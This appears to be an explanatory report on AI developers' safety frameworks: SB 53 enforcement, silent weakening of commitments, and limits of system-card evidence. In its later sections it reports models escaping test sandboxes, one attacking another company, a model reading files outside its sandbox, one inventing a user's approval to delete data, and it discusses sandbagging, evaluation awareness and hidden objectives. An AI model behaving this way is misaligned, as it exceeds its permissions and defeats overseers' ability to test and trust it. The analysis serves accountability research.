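The framework makes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group the final judge of whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. It has no such rule for an ambiguous safeguard, but OpenAI's leaders appoint the group, can act without it and make the final decision on every release, although the company's board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI is therefore the first to interpret the sentence it wrote, and it can release a model based on that interpretation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before release.

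A court could decide afterwards, but only if California's attorney general brought a case. Courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever drafted it. A safety framework is not a contract, and OpenAI could argue that the state shouldn't fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule. That argument is weaker when the company wrote the rule itself, because accepting it would reward careless drafting. Good faith might not help OpenAI much either. Under SB 53, good faith can excuse a misleading statement, such as the line about activating safeguards, but not a failure to follow the framework.

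The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors have good reason to withhold this, since news of an investigation can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. But it meant the Midas Project could not tell whether the office was investigating, had decided that OpenAI was right, or had not read the complaint.

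OpenAI answered the allegation, though only through a spokesperson and a note in the card. SB 53 didn't require an answer, and the one OpenAI gave left out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. The card doesn't specify what result would have counted as long-range autonomy, how the Safety Advisory Group reached its view, or whether OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before or after it decided on the rating. The timing matters because a company that finds a flaw in its rules during a routine review is in a different position from one that finds it when the rules are about to delay a product.

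The card says that OpenAI withheld its full Safeguards Report on cyber misuse, partly because some details could help attackers. It mentions no equivalent report on misalignment, which suggests that OpenAI never wrote one. State officials may know more, because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

### What happened to the wording

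OpenAI promised in the system card to state its meaning more clearly in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. The question soon extended beyond a single coding tool when, in March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for a High rating in cybersecurity.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document written for regulators, which states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of California's law. It keeps the old definition of High in cybersecurity almost word for word, now as the second of three tiers, but drops the list of safeguards that went with the rating. It says instead that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and adjusts them to the model and its use. A separate set of tiers covers loss of control over a model, and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.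 The assessments apply to internal use, but only "in some cases".

The new framework therefore omits the disputed sentence without clarifying it. If the Midas Project made the same comparison today, it would have to argue that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate", which is far harder to show from a system card.

OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework and describes it as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But the framework's legal standing seems to have changed. In February, Nolan reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI's commitments were now legally binding. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, called the framework a voluntary commitment. That article still listed protections against deceptive behaviour in heavy internal use among the consequences of a High rating, so the promised clarification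 had apparently not appeared.

By then OpenAI's defence was weaker for its newer models. Two of them had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". Even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework, models like these would need the misalignment safeguards, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, but promised a technical report after its review.

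### Whether complaints discourage specific promises

OpenAI was open to this complaint because it had been fairly specific and candid. If the card had left out the weakness in the monitoring, the Midas Project would have had to base its argument on the omission. Another company's lawyers could easily conclude that the company should promise and admit less, which would leave outsiders worse off than if nobody had complained. The new framework looks like an example of this.

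The timing suggests a different cause, at least in part. Anthropic published a separate plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect and well before the complaint. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company's view that under the law such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Yet Gallagher describes the plan as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. OpenAI's new framework also serves as its public summary under the EU's code of practice, so the company had reason to write one anyway. The law's fines may therefore have made both companies cautious, even without scrutiny from a watchdog group.

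Keeping specific promises is also burdensome. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out suitable safeguards. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra after it reached a critical threshold, and that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". So a specific promise can still influence a company that has moved its legal commitments elsewhere, although pausing "some" work may be less than the framework requires.

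Johnston's answer to the objection is that the law requires very little. A developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. If OpenAI had added the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its table before the release and published the change with a reason, the Midas Project would have had no case. Critics could then have argued about whether the change was wise. That seems a modest requirement for a company allowed to write its own rules, and a company that finds even this too risky probably wasn't promising much.

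This answer works for honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop a company from being vague from the start. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Gallagher would have someone other than the developers write the minimum standards, as an independent board does for company accounts in the United States. She reports that the policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53 may be stronger because it doesn't prescribe standards while the technology is changing so fast. But a minimum standard could leave the choice of tests open and only require a company to name the safeguards that follow from each danger rating, which OpenAI's old framework did and its new one does not.

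## How safety frameworks change after publication

OpenAI's new framework omitted the sentence at the centre of the Midas Project's complaint, and people noticed because they had already argued about it in public. Few people outside the company watch the dozens of other commitments a framework contains. In a September 2026 study, Zhu measured how many changes to such commitments a reader could learn about from the companies' own explanations.

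Zhu collected 43 files covering every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that adopted them after the Seoul summit, along with whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Five of the developers had never issued a new version. The other seven had issued nineteen in total, and Zhu compared twelve of these with the versions they replaced, one commitment at a time.

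### How Zhu counts a silent change

Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether it writes "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the old version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the new version, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. The twelve revisions produced 710 entries.

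A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording and renumbering don't count. If the company in the power-grid example replaced "two weeks" of outside attacks with "a suitable period", Zhu would record a weakening. A change that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another also counts as a weakening.

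Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would know about the change. The change would be announced if the explanation said, "We no longer guarantee outside testers two weeks." It would be partly announced if the explanation said, "We have updated our approach to outside testing," because the reader would learn which commitment changed but not whether it became stronger or weaker. It would be silent if the explanation didn't mention outside testing.

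The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 10 material changes and announces 3 fully, 4 partly and 3 not at all. Its strict rate is 70%, which counts the 7 changes it announced only partly or not at all. Its lenient rate is 30%, which counts only the 3 it didn't announce.

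### What the study found

Companies gave some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict standard (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) and 30% under the lenient one (26 to 35%). The companies properly announced about a third of the changes, alluded to another third and left out the rest.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
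|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions, which contained 88 material changes, and published no explanation for any of them, so they have no rate.

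Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while saying in a blog post that it had sharpened its definitions. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. Meta was more open, stating in its changelog that its response to a model at its High threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That is a large weakening, but outsiders who object to it can see exactly what changed.

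Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% (70 to 80%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that the frameworks as a whole became much weaker. With the new commitments included, weakenings, removals and moves make up a little under half of all material changes.

Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is that the people who write a changelog know which changes they intended and overlook the others, which would explain the silence but not why weakenings were silent more often. The other is that organisations advertise what looks good and keep quiet about the rest. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the difference better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

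The evidence for that explanation is fairly thin. Under the lenient standard, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often. They were vaguer about the weakenings, however.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first pass and did the repeat codings used as checks. Claude's large role is awkward because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, but Zhu checked the quotations against the original texts and released the full coding sheet so that others can dispute any entry.

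The repeat codings mostly matched on which commitments had changed, but less so on whether the company had announced the change. On that second question, in a sample of fifty entries, two other Claude models' agreement with Zhu fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates, 52% and 55%, were still close to Zhu's 58%. Rechecking the disputed entries across the whole study lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote.

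Both figures also depend on how one divides the text into commitments. If a company describes its changes to testing in one general line, splitting its testing promise into three commitments turns one silent change into three. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Explanations with more separate items tended to leave less out, and length made less difference, but eight revisions are too few to confirm either pattern or to show which kinds of explanation work best.

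One of Zhu's main examples shows how much judgement the coding takes. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In the 2024 version it said instead that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", which Zhu codes as a silent weakening. But Anthropic said in the 2024 changelog that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and in the 2025 version it still promised to pause training in some circumstances. Readers might therefore disagree about whether the changelog hid a weakening or the promise survived in different words.

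### Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors: if it is clearly ahead in building highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals can make a convincing case for the safety of theirs.

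By Zhu's count, Anthropic made 86 material changes in this revision. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Williams and Freund also list changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research group GovAI. The table combines examples from both sources.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards fell short | Only in two situations that depend on rivals | Detailed |
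| Security against state-backed theft of models | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry | General |
| Trigger for a full assessment | A fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of improvements | Reports every three to six months | Gave the new schedule but not the loss of the old trigger |
| Watch list of other worrying capabilities | A commitment to maintain one | None | None |
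| Independent security audits | Plans for audits, in some detail | Looser wording in a separate document | None |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | No reason in the policy |

Anthropic also added risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections.

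Anthropic promises in its policy to record the differences between versions in the changelog. The 2024 changelog described eleven changes under separate headings. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 describes the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. In that post, Anthropic (2026) explained at length why it was restructuring the policy, but didn't list the changes. By Zhu's count, the company announced 28 of the 86 changes in full and 31 in part, and left out 27.

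Anthropic's main defence was that the danger from AI depends on every developer. If one company paused while less careful companies carried on, it said, those companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. Anthropic also said that its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but couldn't show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act. It added that governments had lost interest in regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

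Some of this was true of the old policy too. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They say that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that some of those people have now lost trust in its other commitments. Their reaction was "rather negative" at first but became more favourable, because they would rather a company admitted its limits than left a promise in place that it wouldn't follow.

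Outsiders could have this argument because Anthropic had told them about the pause. They had much less chance to argue about the changes to the watch list or the audits, which they could find only by comparing the two texts. The silent revision rate weights these changes equally, so it can't show that the most important one was also among the best explained.

### What a marked-up copy solves

A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. Among the twelve developers, only Anthropic publishes redlines. Its policy page links to them for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision (Anthropic, 2026).

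Version 3.1 followed in April. Anthropic said it contained two clarifications that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy" and smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced this revision separately and found five material changes among 61 commitments, four of them weakenings. The redline marks all five. Without it, two would have been silent under the strict standard, including a change to the comparison that determines which internal models a risk report must cover.

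Software can generate a redline, so a company can't forget a change or decide that it isn't worth mentioning. But the reader still has to work out which changes matter. This was manageable for version 3.1, whose redline had only fifteen marked passages, six of them trivial. A redline of version 3.0 would probably have marked nearly everything and been little easier to use than the two full texts. A redline also doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, and Anthropic didn't explain this for two of the five changes in version 3.1. Zhu's measure is therefore a little generous in giving every redlined revision a rate of zero.

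### Justifying changes and listing them

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, gives a large developer 30 days to publish "a justification" for a material change to its framework. A company can give its reason for a change without making clear what it changed. Microsoft's changelog, for example, includes the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The reader learns the reason, but not that Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve.

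The power-grid company could do the same on a larger scale by weakening ten commitments, including the two weeks of outside testing, and explaining that it had "moved to a more flexible approach as the science of testing matures". This justification might be a good one, but the researcher would still have to find the ten changes herself before she could object to any of them.

Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. The EU's code of practice comes closer to this by requiring a changelog, but Zhu thinks a brief, general statement would satisfy the code too, and the changelog goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

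A list of material changes would help readers check each change against the framework's text, even though the company would decide which changes were material and might describe a weakening as a clarification. In California, a list that left out an important weakening might also break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, whereas a vague justification is hard to call misleading.

So far there is no sign that the duty to justify has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five made afterwards, but eight cases are too few to show the law's effect. In its latest revision, on 30 June 2026, xAI made 44 material changes to its framework, and Zhu found no explanation for them. If xAI counts as a large developer and this is its framework under SB 53, it should have published a justification by the end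 of July. An outsider could complain to the attorney general about the missing justification using only public documents, unless xAI published one that Zhu missed.

Outsiders need the earlier versions of a framework to contest changes to it. Anthropic's duty to justify changes probably applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework, its separate plan for SB 53, rather than to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The plan's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In March, for example, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". But Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the document, so readers can't check the changelog against the old text.

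Anthropic may keep only the current version on that portal, and the provision on modifications doesn't require it to keep earlier ones there. But a reader without the earlier tiers can't tell whether Anthropic has lowered any of them. Requiring companies to keep old versions online would cost them very little and would help outsiders more than a better changelog, because anyone with both texts can mark the differences.

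Two different texts can also have the same version number, because companies sometimes replace a file without changing the number. Zhu found nine such cases. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but Meta deleted the words "match or" from its statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model equal to the current best.

### How specific the frameworks are

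Even a perfect list of changes would be of limited use if the original commitments were vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for "we will".

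Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, since nuclear operators had decades to develop their practices. A developer that copied the best provision any AI company already has on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the technology's novelty doesn't fully explain the low scores.

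All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the companies would accept. Most used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

The scores measure documents, so a careful company can score worse than a careless one that writes more. Frameworks also get credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. Until June 2026, for example, xAI's framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That is a very lax limit, but a reader could compare it with a test score. xAI has since replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk and a margin of security. The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework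 that came third, from the Emirati company G42, and they disclose this. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it does not reflect the February rewrite.

### The case for letting frameworks change

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. It had promised a round every three months but found that this pushed staff to test often rather than well, so it extended the interval to six months. Zhu's method would count the longer interval as a weakening, but it may well have made the tests better. A company that could never revise its framework would have to keep following rules it knew were bad, or promise very little from the start.

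Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, makes a broader argument for flexibility in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause for years if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation. His argument matters to outsiders because they depend on the company's own assessments and would be worse off if a strict promise made those assessments less honest.

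But the same argument could excuse removing almost any strict promise, because every threshold with burdensome consequences gives a company a reason not to admit crossing it. An independent assessor would also relieve that pressure while leaving the promise in place. Karnofsky favours outside review of the company's risk reports but regards it as experimental.

Karnofsky argues that commitments a company can revise at any time still have value because revising them is hard in practice, since the rewrite took a year of effort. Karnofsky would also like people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser commitment is a worse one. That is reasonable, but people can do it only if they know what the revision contains, so the argument for flexible frameworks also supports listing the changes.

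Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, liked the new policy's emphasis on reporting risks but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company with flexible rules could persuade itself to accept a little more danger at each step, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Each revision came with a redline, but the redlines don't show how far the policy has moved in total. To see that, a reader has to compare version 2.2 with version 3.4, which is possible because Anthropic has kept the old versions online.

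## What system cards let a reader check

An outsider needs the system card to check whether a developer ran the tests its framework promised, and before the disclosure laws she could not count on having one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, calling the release experimental. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and added fuller safety results at the end of April. Critics could hardly dispute tests they had not seen, so they objected to the delay. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. SB 53 has since fixed most of this problem by requiring publication at release.

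Disclosure in general had not been improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators covering how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The fall may be partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and most of the large American developers scored in between. That edition came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

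The index also covers much that has little to do with contesting a safety test. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI listed the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's June 2026 models as undisclosed. The researcher in the power-grid example would not need most of those details, but she would want to know how the company ran the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and hacking. Anyone can use Fable, while only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos directly. The card's length makes it a fair place to see how far a reader can follow a single result.

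### From a claim to its evidence

Developers test models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Anthropic claims that its Mythos 5.1 model tries to reach resources outside the sandbox about as often as its Opus 5 model does, and significantly less often than the earlier Mythos 5.

The evidence comes from an automated audit. An AI investigator takes a scenario from a list of about 2,100, most of them handwritten, and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under study. The investigator can play the user, write the model's instructions, invent tools and rewind the conversation to try again. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions for each model. Another AI model scored every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including sandbox escape, and Anthropic charted the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

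This supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 tries to escape. The average includes many sessions where escape was unlikely to come up, and Anthropic warns that the scores are hard to interpret except by comparing models. Suppose, for illustration, that scores run from 1 to 10 and that only 41 of the 4,100 sessions gave the model any reason to escape. If it scored 10 in all of those and 1 everywhere else, its average would be 1.09, so a model that tries to escape every time it has a reason to could still have a very low bar on the chart.

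The real number of such sessions matters because Anthropic found that the model sometimes tried to break out of the sandbox when it couldn't finish a task otherwise. Those attempts failed. Anthropic says it needs more scenarios of this kind, but it doesn't report how many it ran or in what share of them the model tried to break out.

Anthropic also reports in the card that, in one of thousands of trials with an unnamed outside partner, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in the partner's sandbox and read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then discovered that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity because the models did not hide what they did and changed nothing outside the test. It also admits that outside evaluators caught this and other recent cases that its own tests missed. The audit's averages alone would have given a reader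 no reason to suspect any of this.

### What it would take to repeat the test

| Needed for a repeat | What Anthropic discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5.1 | General access to it |
| Prompts | The number of scenarios and their broad subjects | The scenarios themselves |
| Tools | Linux desktops and coding agents, sometimes with Anthropic's own code and real staff sessions | The test environments, code and sessions |
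| Number of runs | About 4,100 sessions per model | How many gave the model a reason to escape |
| Effort to draw out the behaviour | What the investigator model could do | How long it kept trying in each session |
| Scoring | The judge (Mythos 5), a one-line definition and average scores | The judge's full instructions and the share of sessions with an attempt |

Anthropic gives no specific reason for any of these gaps, although some have plausible ones. Its internal code is commercially valuable and could help an attacker. A published list of scenarios could end up in the training data of later models, which would then be tested on scenarios they were trained on. Neither reason applies to the missing counts. Anthropic could report, for example, that 60 sessions involved an impossible task and that the model tried to escape in 25 of them, without helping an attacker or a rival. SB 53 doesn't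 require Anthropic to explain why the counts are missing, because they were omitted rather than redacted.

Anthropic was more explicit about another omission. It gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked the model whether a draft of the card's alignment section was a fair account. It told the model it did not want to disclose commercially sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing its models, or publish claims it could not stand behind. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but pointed out that Anthropic's staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations, which the card covers only in aggregate. Anthropic replied in the card that it needed outside parties' approval to describe the other two and that it considered neither as concerning as the sandbox incident.

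A reader therefore knows that there were two more observations and why she can't read about them, as a good redaction note should ensure. But she is relying on a reviewer that Anthropic built and instructed. The same model had also been an investigator and the judge in the audit, and it was one of the models being compared.

Sometimes a system card omits the rule for deciding what a result means. The November card for Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise in which 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the company's next biological threshold, but objects that readers don't know what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, they can see the scores rise with each release but can't show that Anthropic should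 have acted.

### Why the number of runs matters

Suppose a company reports that its model never failed a safety test. If the model's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

- highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

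This limit is 26% for ten runs, just under 1% for 300, and about 0.1% for 3,000. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular model. If the company doesn't disclose the number of runs, a reader can't calculate the limit, because "no failures" could describe ten runs or 3,000.

For the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic checked 300 randomly chosen transcripts from its hacking tests for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in order to seem less capable. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10. The rate of sandbagging in those tests is probably below 1% if the grader catches every case, or below about 2% if it catches only half. Anthropic doesn't report what share of cases the grader catches. The company calls the check lightweight and says it generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

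Anthropic also reports that, in one fixed set of training environments, its classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing passwords or other credentials. It doesn't give the number of episodes, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the rate. Across the full training mix, which included newer environments, the classifier flagged 0.43% of episodes, counting attempts the model abandoned.

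A percentage without a total causes the opposite difficulty. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it supplied a quotation the user had never written. To take two hypothetical totals, there would be fewer than 100 such cases in a million responses, but there could be nearly 100,000 in a billion. A reader might reasonably feel very differently about those two results.

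Small tests also miss rare events. If the partner's sandbox incident had a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening per run, a test of 300 runs would miss it about 90% of the time, yet a popular model might do something similar every day. Anthropic has considered whether a model could deliberately misbehave too rarely to show up in a test. It asked Mythos 5.1 to take a particular harmless action 1% of the time, in several settings with 4,000 samples each. The model never took the action in settings where it had to find its own source of randomness. Anthropic gives the number of samples, so a reader can calculate that the true rate in each of those settings was probably below 0.08%, far short of the 1% target.

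Even a search of many transcripts can mislead readers if it leaves some out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered the omission only because it was gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run either search.

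### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption fails if the model can tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Then:

- failure rate in use = failure rate in tests ÷ (1 − s)

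If a model fails ten of 1,000 tests, its observed failure rate is 1%. But if it recognised 800 of the tests (s = 0.8) and passed all of those, the ten failures came from the other 200, so its failure rate in use is 5%. Test recognition also weakens a clean result. If a model passes all of 300 tests but recognised 240 of them, only 60 count as evidence, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

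These figures are also illustrative and rest on strict assumptions. A model that always suspects it is being tested will behave well in real use too. If the model in the example mistook half of its real work for a test, its failure rate in use would be 2.5%. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 apparently regarded its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. A test would then exaggerate the danger, unless the model at some point mistook a real system for a fake one.

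Developers now acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outsider has already based an objection on such an admission. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had studied the model's internal activity during the automated audit and found that in 43% of transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a concrete choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspecting a test changed the model's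 behaviour, or even in which direction.

This is a serious gap. Putting 43% into the formula would multiply every observed failure rate by about 1.75, but a reader has no grounds for doing so. The model may have behaved better in all those transcripts, in which case the audit makes it look safer than it is. Or it may only have laid out its answers to please a grader, with no effect on safety. Anthropic could investigate by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and rerunning the same scenarios. Outsiders can't, because they would need the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which Anthropic keeps secret. No law gives cheema a right to an answer, even though the objection is specific and uses Anthropic's own figures.

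### Whether tests can support the claims at all

More detail would remedy the gaps described so far, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that it would not be enough for the most important claims. Behavioural assurance means evidence from what a model does, including ordinary tests and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. In their view, AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of properties that behaviour may not reveal, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout its tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a regulator can't use the record to distinguish them.

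They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the result to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Anthropic's sandbox comparison is fragile by their definition, since outsiders can't rerun it. Using it to show that Mythos 5.1 will stay inside its sandbox in real use would also go beyond the evidence, which covers only simulated scenarios.

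Seth and Sankarapu argue that a claim that a model lacks some property needs evidence from inside the model as well as behavioural tests. They accept that behavioural tests alone are enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a particular ability. One way to get that internal evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers who ran the study had access to weights and internal data that independent verifiers don't normally get.

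The paper is weaker on what governance "demands". It classifies 21 laws and other instruments by comparing the access their evidence requires with the access verifiers have, and it puts SB 53 in the worst category. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu concede that their classification rests partly on judgement and that they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of SB 1047, although SB 53 has its own fines. It would be fairer to say that these laws let developers make claims their tests can't support.

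The best reply is that governments seldom need proof of absence. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept evidence that a failure is sufficiently unlikely, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do.

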